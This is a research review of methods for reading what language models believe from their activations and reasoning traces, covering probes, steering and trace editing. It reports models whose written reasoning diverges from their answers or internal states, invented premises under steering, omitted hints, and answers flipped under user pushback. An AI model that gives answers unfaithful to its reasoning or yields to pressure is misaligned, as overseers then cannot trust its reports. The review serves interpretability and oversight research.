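A final-answer probe can succeed for the same reason. Early in a trace, the activations might contain a misread number, a choice of method or a leaning towards option B, and any of these could predict the answer before the model has one. When Boppana and colleagues decoded answers early on easy questions, their probe alone couldn't show whether the activations contained the answer or something that would lead to it. Their forced answers are better evidence that the answer was already available, because the model itself produced them.

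Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained separate probes to predict a model's next tokens, the length of its reasoning and its final answer. One task was to say whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list. The final-answer probe's accuracy stayed at about 50%, or chance, until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, early activations gave some indication of the answer, which the researchers attribute to rough pattern matching rather than a worked-out plan.

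A probe may predict what a model will write from information the model doesn't use to write it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets whose first line ended in a word such as "fright". In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a linear probe could often predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break. They replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost none did. Those two models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break predicted the ending without affecting it.

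### Early truth probes and their critics

A truth probe avoids this problem because its target is whether a statement is true, rather than something the model will write. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, recorded activations while two models processed true and false statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics and tested it on a sixth. The network was right 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model, whereas one of the models did little better than guessing when asked directly. They described the probe as detecting what the model "believes".

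They also explained how a model could write a falsehood and then represent it internally as false. The model may begin with a likely phrase, such as "Pluto is the smallest", that it has no good way to finish. GPT-4 completed that sentence by wrongly calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

Azaria and Mitchell's method needs statements already labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already found a way to do without labels. They paired each question with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no", and trained a probe to minimise

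loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two readings add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one option. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's stayed above 80%. The model seemed to have kept the right belief and only stopped expressing it.

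Before proposing their four conditions for belief, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retested both methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The labelled probe failed their coherence test on sentences containing "not". Five of six versions trained without such sentences scored below 50% on them, so they tended to get them backwards. Adding some negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–63%.

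The probe without labels reached a loss close to zero but was right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the model's last layer, its average reading was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. Only one sentence in each pair contains "not", so the probe could satisfy the formula by detecting that word, whether or not the sentence was true.

Better training data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also had a conceptual objection. For any statement x, and any further property C such as being commonly believed,

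P(x is true and C) + P(x is false or not C) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the same consistency test as a probe for truth.

They also doubted that even an accurate probe would show what the model believes. They imagined an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's advice. The forecasts depend entirely on that advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and follows his own advice when he buys shares. Likewise, a probe might use a model's representations of rust and strain to predict accurately that a bridge will fail, even if the model never draws that conclusion itself.

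The same problem affects the size of a reading. The formula that Burns and colleagues used rewards a probe for moving from 0.6 to 0.99, however confident the model is. If the engineer had trained her probe this way, it might read 0.9 when the model leaned only slightly towards "fails".

### Disagreement without lying

A contradiction between a probe and what a model writes doesn't establish that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examines such disagreements in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using three sets of questions, and describes three types. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others. The paper uses "deception" only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently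 wrong, and it keeps the quotation marks because this pattern doesn't show that the model intends to mislead.

"Deception" was rare on two of the three datasets. It was more common on the third, but the probe also made more errors there. Most disagreements arose when either the probe or the model had low confidence. The probes were better calibrated, so they could do better overall without being confidently correct on more questions.

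Combining the probe with the model's own answers gives further evidence against lying. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time. If the probe had captured all the information the model had, and the output had only distorted it, including the output shouldn't have improved accuracy.

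The comparison also favours probes because they are trained on many labelled answers, while the model receives only the question. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points.

If the bridge is unsound and the model writes in its trace that the bridge certainly passes, a probe reading of 0.9 for "fails" would count as "deception" in their scheme. The disagreement is much weaker if the model writes only that the bridge probably passes.

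### What later work changed

Whether a probe fails on negated sentences can depend on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about which country a city is in. The probes in layers 4 to 10 labelled nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true, while those in the middle layers did well on both negated and affirmative statements. The early layers seem to represent whether a sentence is negated, and later layers whether it is true. But this doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers of a different model.

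Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of claim can fail on a slightly more complex version. They trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on lists of five. It scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the direction in the activations that separated true from false, and for simple facts the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one.

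The engineer asked the model a question about a load test, which takes many steps. A probe trained on short, simple statements about bridges could therefore fail on her case even if it did very well on similar statements. Poulis and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and used probes trained on one task at a time. Mendozza and Søgaard found that training truth probes on more varied data can make them more consistent across subjects.

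### Two probes at the same token

Final-answer probes have a different weakness. When a model compares several candidates in its reasoning, it has to write their names, and just before it writes each one, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name happens to be the final answer, a probe may be detecting only the upcoming word, which researchers could misread as a decision.

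Han, Kim and Jeon (2026, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*) separated a model's belief from the words it is about to write by training two probes at the same token. Their main test, DecisionDepth, consists of invented puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so the wording doesn't give away the answer. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning as ordinary text and solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles.

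The researchers looked at the 353 correct solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the activations at the token just before that wrong name, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

The two probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next candidate named is always a wrong one in these cases, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would predict the next name correctly 1/(K − 1) of the time. Averaged over the puzzles, chance was 0.186 for the final answer and 0.234 for the next name.

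The probe for the next name was 0.966 accurate, and the probe for the final answer was 0.221 accurate. The difference between their improvements over chance is

gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could almost always identify that candidate from the model's activations, while the final-answer probe did little better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 for the candidate about to be named and 0.240 for the final answer, and a gap of 0.575.

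Han and colleagues also measured the final-answer probe's accuracy around the point where the answer first appeared in Qwen3.5-4B's conclusion. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after the answer, it fell to 0.389. We wouldn't expect a settled belief to disappear as soon as the model has written its answer, though the model could have stored the answer at tokens that this probe didn't read.

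In another experiment, they took the activations from just before the model named one candidate and replaced them with activations from just before it named another. The next name switched to the second candidate in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. They treat this result as exploratory. It isn't surprising that the activations just before a word control that word, but the result suggests that what a model is about to write can change without affecting its conclusion.

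### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues found the opposite result in another model, Qwen3-8B, when it answered multiple-choice questions with its thinking mode on. This time they used attention probes, which read the whole trace so far, to predict either the model's final answer or the next option it would mention. They tested the probes wherever those two options differed. At layer 22, the final-answer probe beat a baseline that always guessed the most common letter by 0.628, while the next-mention probe beat its own such baseline by 0.230.

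The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.402 even before the trace had mentioned any option, so it wasn't simply copying letters from the trace. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, whereas a truth probe should have predicted the correct answer more often than the model's.

The researchers changed the model, the task, the tokens and the type of probe all at once, so they didn't explain the reversal. They tried to test both models on both tasks with a single method, but the next-mention probes didn't learn reliably on the DecisionDepth puzzles. In one model, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their error on the training data. A probe's failure to learn isn't evidence that the information is missing, so they drew no conclusion from these runs.

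The researchers were able to run Qwen3.5-4B on the multiple-choice questions, and at layer 19 the final answer was again easier to read than the next option mentioned, so the reversal may not come from the choice of model. But they wrote the rules for that run after an earlier check had failed, and they count it only as exploratory. The size of the difference is also hard to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next option mentioned keeps changing, which makes the final answer an easier target.

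### Controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe has memorised its training data. They gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels. The language model couldn't have represented these labels, so a probe could succeed only by learning which label went with which word. A probe built from a small neural network was 97.3% accurate at identifying parts of speech, but it was also 92.8% accurate on the random labels. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and only 71.2% accurate on the random labels, so its success on parts of speech is better evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, we can't tell whether a probe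 with low selectivity has relied on irrelevant features.

Shuffling the labels can also reveal whether a probe relies on a shortcut. In another experiment, on a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, Han and colleagues' next-mention probe scored 0.794. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.426, still above the chance level of 0.333. Models tend to discuss options in order, so a probe can beat chance just by learning which letters usually come up. The researchers therefore didn't count this experiment as evidence for their main result.

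A probe might also learn only how far a model is through its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this by shuffling labels only among activations from the same position in the reasoning. A probe that had learned only position would do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, but all 50 of the paper's main probes did better with the real ones.

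When a probe finds nothing, researchers need to know whether it could have detected a signal. Han and colleagues tested this by planting a signal, a representation of the right answer, in Qwen3.5-4B's activations. The final-answer probe's accuracy rose from 0.221 with no planted signal to 0.249 with about a thirtieth of the full signal, 0.317 with a tenth and 0.975 with all of it. Any natural signal of the same kind must therefore have been very weak, but the model could represent its answer in some other way that the probe would miss.

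Larger probes didn't find such a representation in activations from before the reasoning began. The researchers tried four sizes of probe, the largest with 6.3 million parameters. As the probes grew, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new puzzles never exceeded 0.193, compared with 0.176 for chance, so the extra capacity only helped the probes memorise. The researchers didn't repeat this test at the tokens just before a wrong candidate, where their main result comes from, so a larger probe might still find such a representation there.

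Another check is to compare a probe's readings at different points in the trace. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model that decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with a score of 0.664, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631. The probe did no better three-quarters of the way through the trace, but at the end it scored 0.976.

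By then, the activations also carry information from the text the model has just written. Mendi and Bent warn of this for another of their probes, which predicted the model's reason for speaking. At the end of the trace, the probe's readings matched the model's written reason better than the true one. Before the trace, the match with the written reason was largely absent. The score of 0.976 has the same weakness, because the words-only classifier was not given the trace and so can't rule out copying from it.

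### When a probe could outvote the trace

The engineer took her reading at the end of the trace, just after the model wrote that the bridge passes. If the probe were only picking up the model's stated conclusion or its next word, it should read "passes" there, but it reads 0.9 for "fails". However, the trace might have discussed cracks and overloading at length before reaching its verdict, and the probe could be responding to that discussion. To check, she could train a classifier on the full text of similar traces, much as Yuan and colleagues did with the first steps of mathematical reasoning. If that classifier also gives 0.9, the probe has given her no information that she couldn't have got from reading the trace.

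She would also need to know how often the probe is right when it disagrees with a trace. Suppose she tests it on 1,000 bridges whose condition she knows. The probe is right about 930 and the traces are right about 920. They disagree about 110 bridges, and the probe is right about 60 of those. Although the probe is 93% accurate overall, it is right only about 55% of the time when it contradicts a trace, little better than chance.

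Even if the probe were right about all 110, its answers might depend on an inference from the activations that the model never makes. They count against the trace as evidence of what the model believes only if the probe has found something the model itself uses. The engineer can test this only by changing that part of the activations and checking whether the model still keeps lorries off the bridge.

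## Which state produces the answer

We can test causation by changing the activations and seeing whether the traffic plan changes, and every position on belief depends on such tests. A representationalist counts an internal state as a belief only if the model uses it. The best argument for going by the trace was that writing out a long calculation produces the conclusion, and that argument fails if the model would give the same answer without the text. Someone who relies on behaviour also needs to know whether the trace shaped the plan, because if it did, the trace and the plan are not independent evidence.

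Researchers test what causes an answer by cutting the reasoning trace short, editing its text, altering the model's activations, or running the same model with reasoning switched off.

### Cutting the trace short

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to find the point in a trace where the answer stops changing. They tested three reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. After each sentence i, they closed the trace, made the model answer, and recorded pᵢ, the probability of its preferred answer. They define the commitment boundary as

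i* = the sentence i with the largest value of pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Suppose the probability is 0.30 before the trace, and 0.35, 0.33, 0.94 and 0.95 after each of its four sentences in turn. The biggest jump, 0.61, comes at the third sentence, so that sentence is the boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, the biggest jump was typically 4.6 times the next biggest, which suggests the model usually settles on an answer in a single sentence.

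The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of the trace and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. The text after the boundary was often full of doubts and rechecking, but the forced answers hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the process without affecting the answer.

They checked this by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The earlier text matters more, but the comparison is uneven because runs with an altered ending still contained all of the earlier reasoning, whereas runs with an altered beginning had no later text that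 might correct the errors. The ending also has some influence, since altering half its numbers changed 28% of the answers. Perhaps the model sometimes copies its answer from a later restatement.

Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B often favoured one answer and then dropped it for another. On one mathematics test, traces with such switches were more than twice as long as the rest, and separate traces of the same problem tended to pass through the same rejected answers. This looks like real deliberation. But Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results provide little evidence about answers that a model has before it starts to write. They also caution that the text after the boundary may serve other purposes, such as helping with later requests. The bridge model's traffic plan is a response to a later request, so a part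 of the trace that did not affect the verdict could still affect the plan.

### Answers formed before the trace

Cox and colleagues examined the cases that Scalena and colleagues left out. They used five small non-reasoning models that write out their working when asked. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. In one kind, they judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a soldier speaking into his iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima.

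A probe that read the activations just before the trace began predicted the final answer best on tasks where the trace did little to improve accuracy. Its score, where 0.5 is chance, was at least 0.988 on anachronisms and on questions about acceptable behaviour, between 0.808 and 0.961 on sports, and between 0.688 and 0.878 on logic. Reasoning helped most on logic, where Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it wrote out its working. On anachronisms, its accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 87.8%.

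When the researchers replaced the trace with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They also made small edits to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer, which changed between 52% and 78% of answers on the anachronism task. The models could answer these questions without a trace, so a misleading trace can change an answer even when the model doesn't need the trace to produce it.

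The researchers then tried to change the answers by steering. They subtracted the average activations before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers, which gave a direction w. At every token after the prompt, they applied

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, and α sets the strength of the push, with positive values pushing towards "yes" and negative values towards "no". The control experiment used equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to w.

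In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report that steering flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. Steering along w flipped more answers than steering along random directions, especially in the two largest models. This comparison is better evidence than the flip rate alone, because a model so damaged that it could only guess would also flip about half its answers to yes-or-no questions.

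The steered traces went wrong in different ways. Without steering, one model asked about a sentence involving Lionel Messi gave a true premise and the right answer. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Given that a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car is older than the jeep, a steered model correctly worked out that the sports car is older than the wagon, but then agreed that the sports car is the newest.

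The second kind of error suggests that steering can change the answer without changing the argument. But the researchers also steered the model while it wrote the final answer, so they may simply have made the word "yes" more likely. In a random sample of 200 steered traces with wrong answers, a second model found 47 with false premises and a valid conclusion, 40 with true premises and an invalid conclusion, and 108 with both faults. The traces with both faults are less revealing than the others. They became more common as the steering grew stronger, which looks more like general damage than reasoning shaped to support an answer.

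### How people explain their own behaviour

The invented fact about Messi resembles something psychologists have found in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people's behaviour or opinions changed without their realising it. In one, volunteers who had received painful electric shocks agreed to a second round. Some heard a good reason for it, while others heard only that the experimenters were curious. Those given the weaker reason learned faster and had weaker physical reactions, as if the shocks hurt less, but they didn't report significantly less pain. In another, people who wrote essays against their own views moved towards the position they had defended, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion.

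Nisbett and Wilson argue that people may explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, rather than by remembering what did. These explanations are right when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Something similar could explain why reasoning models often leave planted hints out of their traces. It would also fit the steered model, since nothing in the question explained the push towards "yes" and a false fact about Messi made that answer look reasonable.

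The comparison is limited because people in these studies gave their reports afterwards, whereas a model writes its trace before the final answer, so an invented premise in the trace can help cause the answer. Steering may have made the model write that Messi plays basketball, and that sentence may then have led it to the wrong conclusion.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, someone might not know what first drew them to an option but still correctly describe how they chose it. A trace could likewise omit the steering and still record the steps that led to the answer. This defence doesn't work for the sports car example, because the steps in that trace lead to the opposite answer.

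### Rival answers inside the model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B prompts containing a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. They looked for both the false answer and the correct one in the activations while the models reasoned, and did not steer the final answer directly.

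To read a list of activations, they inserted it in place of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model went on to mention Paris or New York. They then calculated

lead = share of readings that mention Paris − share that mention New York

An answer's lead is the share of readings that mention it minus the share that mention the competing answer. If half the readings mention Paris and 15% mention New York, Paris has a lead of 0.35. On factual questions, Gemma's median lead for the true answer was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer neutrally and to −0.35 when the prompt asserted it. Llama's median lead fell only from 0.61 to 0.21 when the prompt asserted the wrong answer. The models usually gave the answer that had the lead.

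The researchers then took activations that encoded the losing answer and added them at intervals during the trace, stopping before the final answer. This moved the probabilities towards the losing answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any movement in that direction as a success, so these figures don't show how often the model changed its answer.

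Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the two representations competing beliefs because they define a belief by its role in guiding behaviour. But they left comparing these representations with the text of the trace for future work. The added activations might have made the model write more about New York, and that text might then have changed the answer. In that case, the activations would have affected the answer through the trace, and it would be a mistake to ask which of the two produced it.

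*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* removed the direction for the answer's token from the activations. On mathematics, this changed whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in up to 23% of cases. On the planning test ProsQA, it did so in up to 55% of cases for a larger model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The direction clearly affects the output, but removing it would make that token harder for the model to produce whether or not the direction represented a belief.

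Steering has worked less well on reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, steering had almost no more effect than random directions, even on anachronisms, where the probe still scored above 0.9. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models' answers depend more on the trace. That would fit the late commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues found in the same model.

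A failed attempt to steer a model is weak evidence about what causes its answer. Han and colleagues tried to steer a model towards a different candidate at the point where it gave its answer, and the answer didn't change in any of 400 cases. They concluded only that their method didn't work.

### Answers that change under pressure

In the tonsil example, Qwen3-32B concluded C in its trace but answered D. Li and colleagues randomized the order of their eight rounds of pushback for each question. The user expressed doubt or disappointment, said that most people disagreed, insulted the answer, claimed to be an expert, and twice suggested a particular wrong answer. The table covers the first time each correct answer flipped, with counts calculated from the researchers' percentages.

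| Test and mode | Questions on which the answer flipped | Reasoning still correct at the first flip |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, reasoning on | 67 | 34 (50.7%) |
| General knowledge, reasoning off | 179 | 23 (12.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning on | 40 | 20 (50.0%) |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning off | 82 | 12 (14.6%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning trace creates the mismatch between reasoning and answer, but the counts suggest a more modest effect. Switching reasoning on raised the number of mismatches from 23 to 34 on one test and from 12 to 20 on the other. Flips in which the reasoning no longer reached the correct answer fell by more, from 156 to 33 and from 70 to 20. The percentage of flips that were mismatches therefore rose mostly because the model was less often persuaded to abandon its reasoning.

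The mismatch was less common on arithmetic problems, at 32%, probably because the answer is the last step of the calculation. GPT-OSS-20B's rate on MMLU-Pro was 52.9%, close to Qwen's, but it was based on only 17 flips. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning and answer as one continuous text, had rates of 19% and 22% on the two tests, also based on few flips.

The researchers added the opening words of an answer after 80 mismatched traces, so that the answer letter would come next. The correct letter was still the most likely one in 84% of these cases, and its average probability was 0.82.

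Chance is one possible reason the model then gives a different letter, because the software may pick each token at random according to the probabilities. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.95 in each of 1,000 replies, about 50 replies will still be wrong, even though the correct letter was the most probable one at the slot in all 50. Researchers who select wrong answers that follow correct traces would collect these replies.

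The rest of the reply could also affect the answer. The test requires a letter immediately, but a model may first write a sentence or two that affects which letter follows. The model may also attend again to the user's objection. Li and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, since the mismatches were concentrated in the rounds where the user suggested a wrong answer. But in the tonsil example, the user had only asked "Are you sure?" And when the researchers used the model's own opening words, the model still favoured the correct letter in the answer slot in 86% of cases. If those words came directly before the letter, only random sampling could still have changed the result.

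In another 197 cases, the trace was wrong but the answer was right. The slot favoured the correct letter in only 1.5% of these and gave it an average probability of 0.05. A random draw would rarely pick such an unlikely letter, so something in the rest of the reply probably changed the outcome. The slot thus tended to agree with the trace whether the trace was right or wrong, presumably because the trace had usually just stated its conclusion. The slot is therefore not independent evidence of what the model believes.

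In these cases, the trace and the activations usually agree with each other and disagree with the answer, so it is still hard to treat the question as a simple choice between the two. If both indicate C but the model answers D, an intellectualist and a representationalist could agree that the model believes the answer is C. Someone who relies on behaviour could agree too, if the model went back to C in later decisions and D turned out to be a slip.

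Li and colleagues tried to correct such slips by having the model rewrite its answer to match the trace whenever the two disagreed, but overall accuracy fell on both tests. On general knowledge, 13% of the rewrites corrected an answer and 56% did harm. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19% and 35%. The researchers attribute this to the traces, which under pressure mention the user's wrong answer as well as the right one. The rule also applies when the trace is wrong and the answer is right, so a rewrite that follows the trace perfectly then replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

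### What interventions can get wrong

Editing a trace can change how the model uses it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B traces that added three-digit numbers in steps. To add 435 to 111, for example, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They changed the 511 to 611 at the start of the second step and checked whether the model would continue with 641. Across all the steps they tested, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time, which suggests that much of the written reasoning has no effect.

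But an altered number is also a mistake, and the model may detect it. When the researchers let the model continue writing after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 cases they checked by hand. They then recorded the model's attention patterns on unedited sums and forced it to use those patterns on edited ones. These patterns show how much the model draws on each earlier token. On the second addition step, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time with the forced patterns, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to change. Forcing it to use patterns from other edited sums gave only 14.7%, so forcing the attention was not enough by itself to produce the effect.

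The model seems to rely on its reasoning trace in ordinary runs, but on other information when the trace contains an error. Tests that edit a trace can therefore underestimate its influence. Cutting a trace short avoids introducing errors, but it forces the model to give an answer that it might have reconsidered with more reasoning.

Successful steering shows that a state can produce an answer, but not that it did so in the original run. Kang and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered a representation that normally had little effect, and this activated a dormant pathway that changed the output. If the engineer added a strong "fails" signal and the model diverted the lorries, she might have created the belief she was looking for. Removing an existing signal is a better test, although other parts of the network can sometimes compensate, which makes a real cause look as if it has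 no effect.

A state can also cause an answer without being a belief. Cox and colleagues think their direction represents general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than a particular answer. If that concept becomes active as a model reads about the iPhone at Iwo Jima, it may amount to a judgment about the sentence, or it may be a loose association that makes "no" more likely. Similarly, a general signal for caution could keep lorries off the bridge without representing anything about the load test.

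### Two interventions on the bridge model

The engineer could copy the conversation at the end of the trace and make one change to each copy. In the first copy, she could lower the "fails" signal while the model plans the traffic, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. If the plan sends lorries back over the bridge only when she lowers that signal, the state behind the 0.9 probably helps to produce the plan.

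To check that this state isn't just caution, she could repeat the film company's request for a bridge that will collapse. If the unaltered model recommends this bridge but stops when she lowers the signal, caution alone is a poor explanation.

In the second copy, she could delete the sentence that says the bridge passes, along with any restatement of it, and then ask for a report and a traffic plan. Deleting text is less likely to make the model look for an error than changing a number is, though the gap could still affect what the model does. If the report changes and the plan stays the same, the written verdict helps produce the report but not the plan.

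She might well get both results. The trace would then control what the model reports, and the internal state would control where it sends the lorries. She would know what caused each response but still have no single state to call the model's belief.
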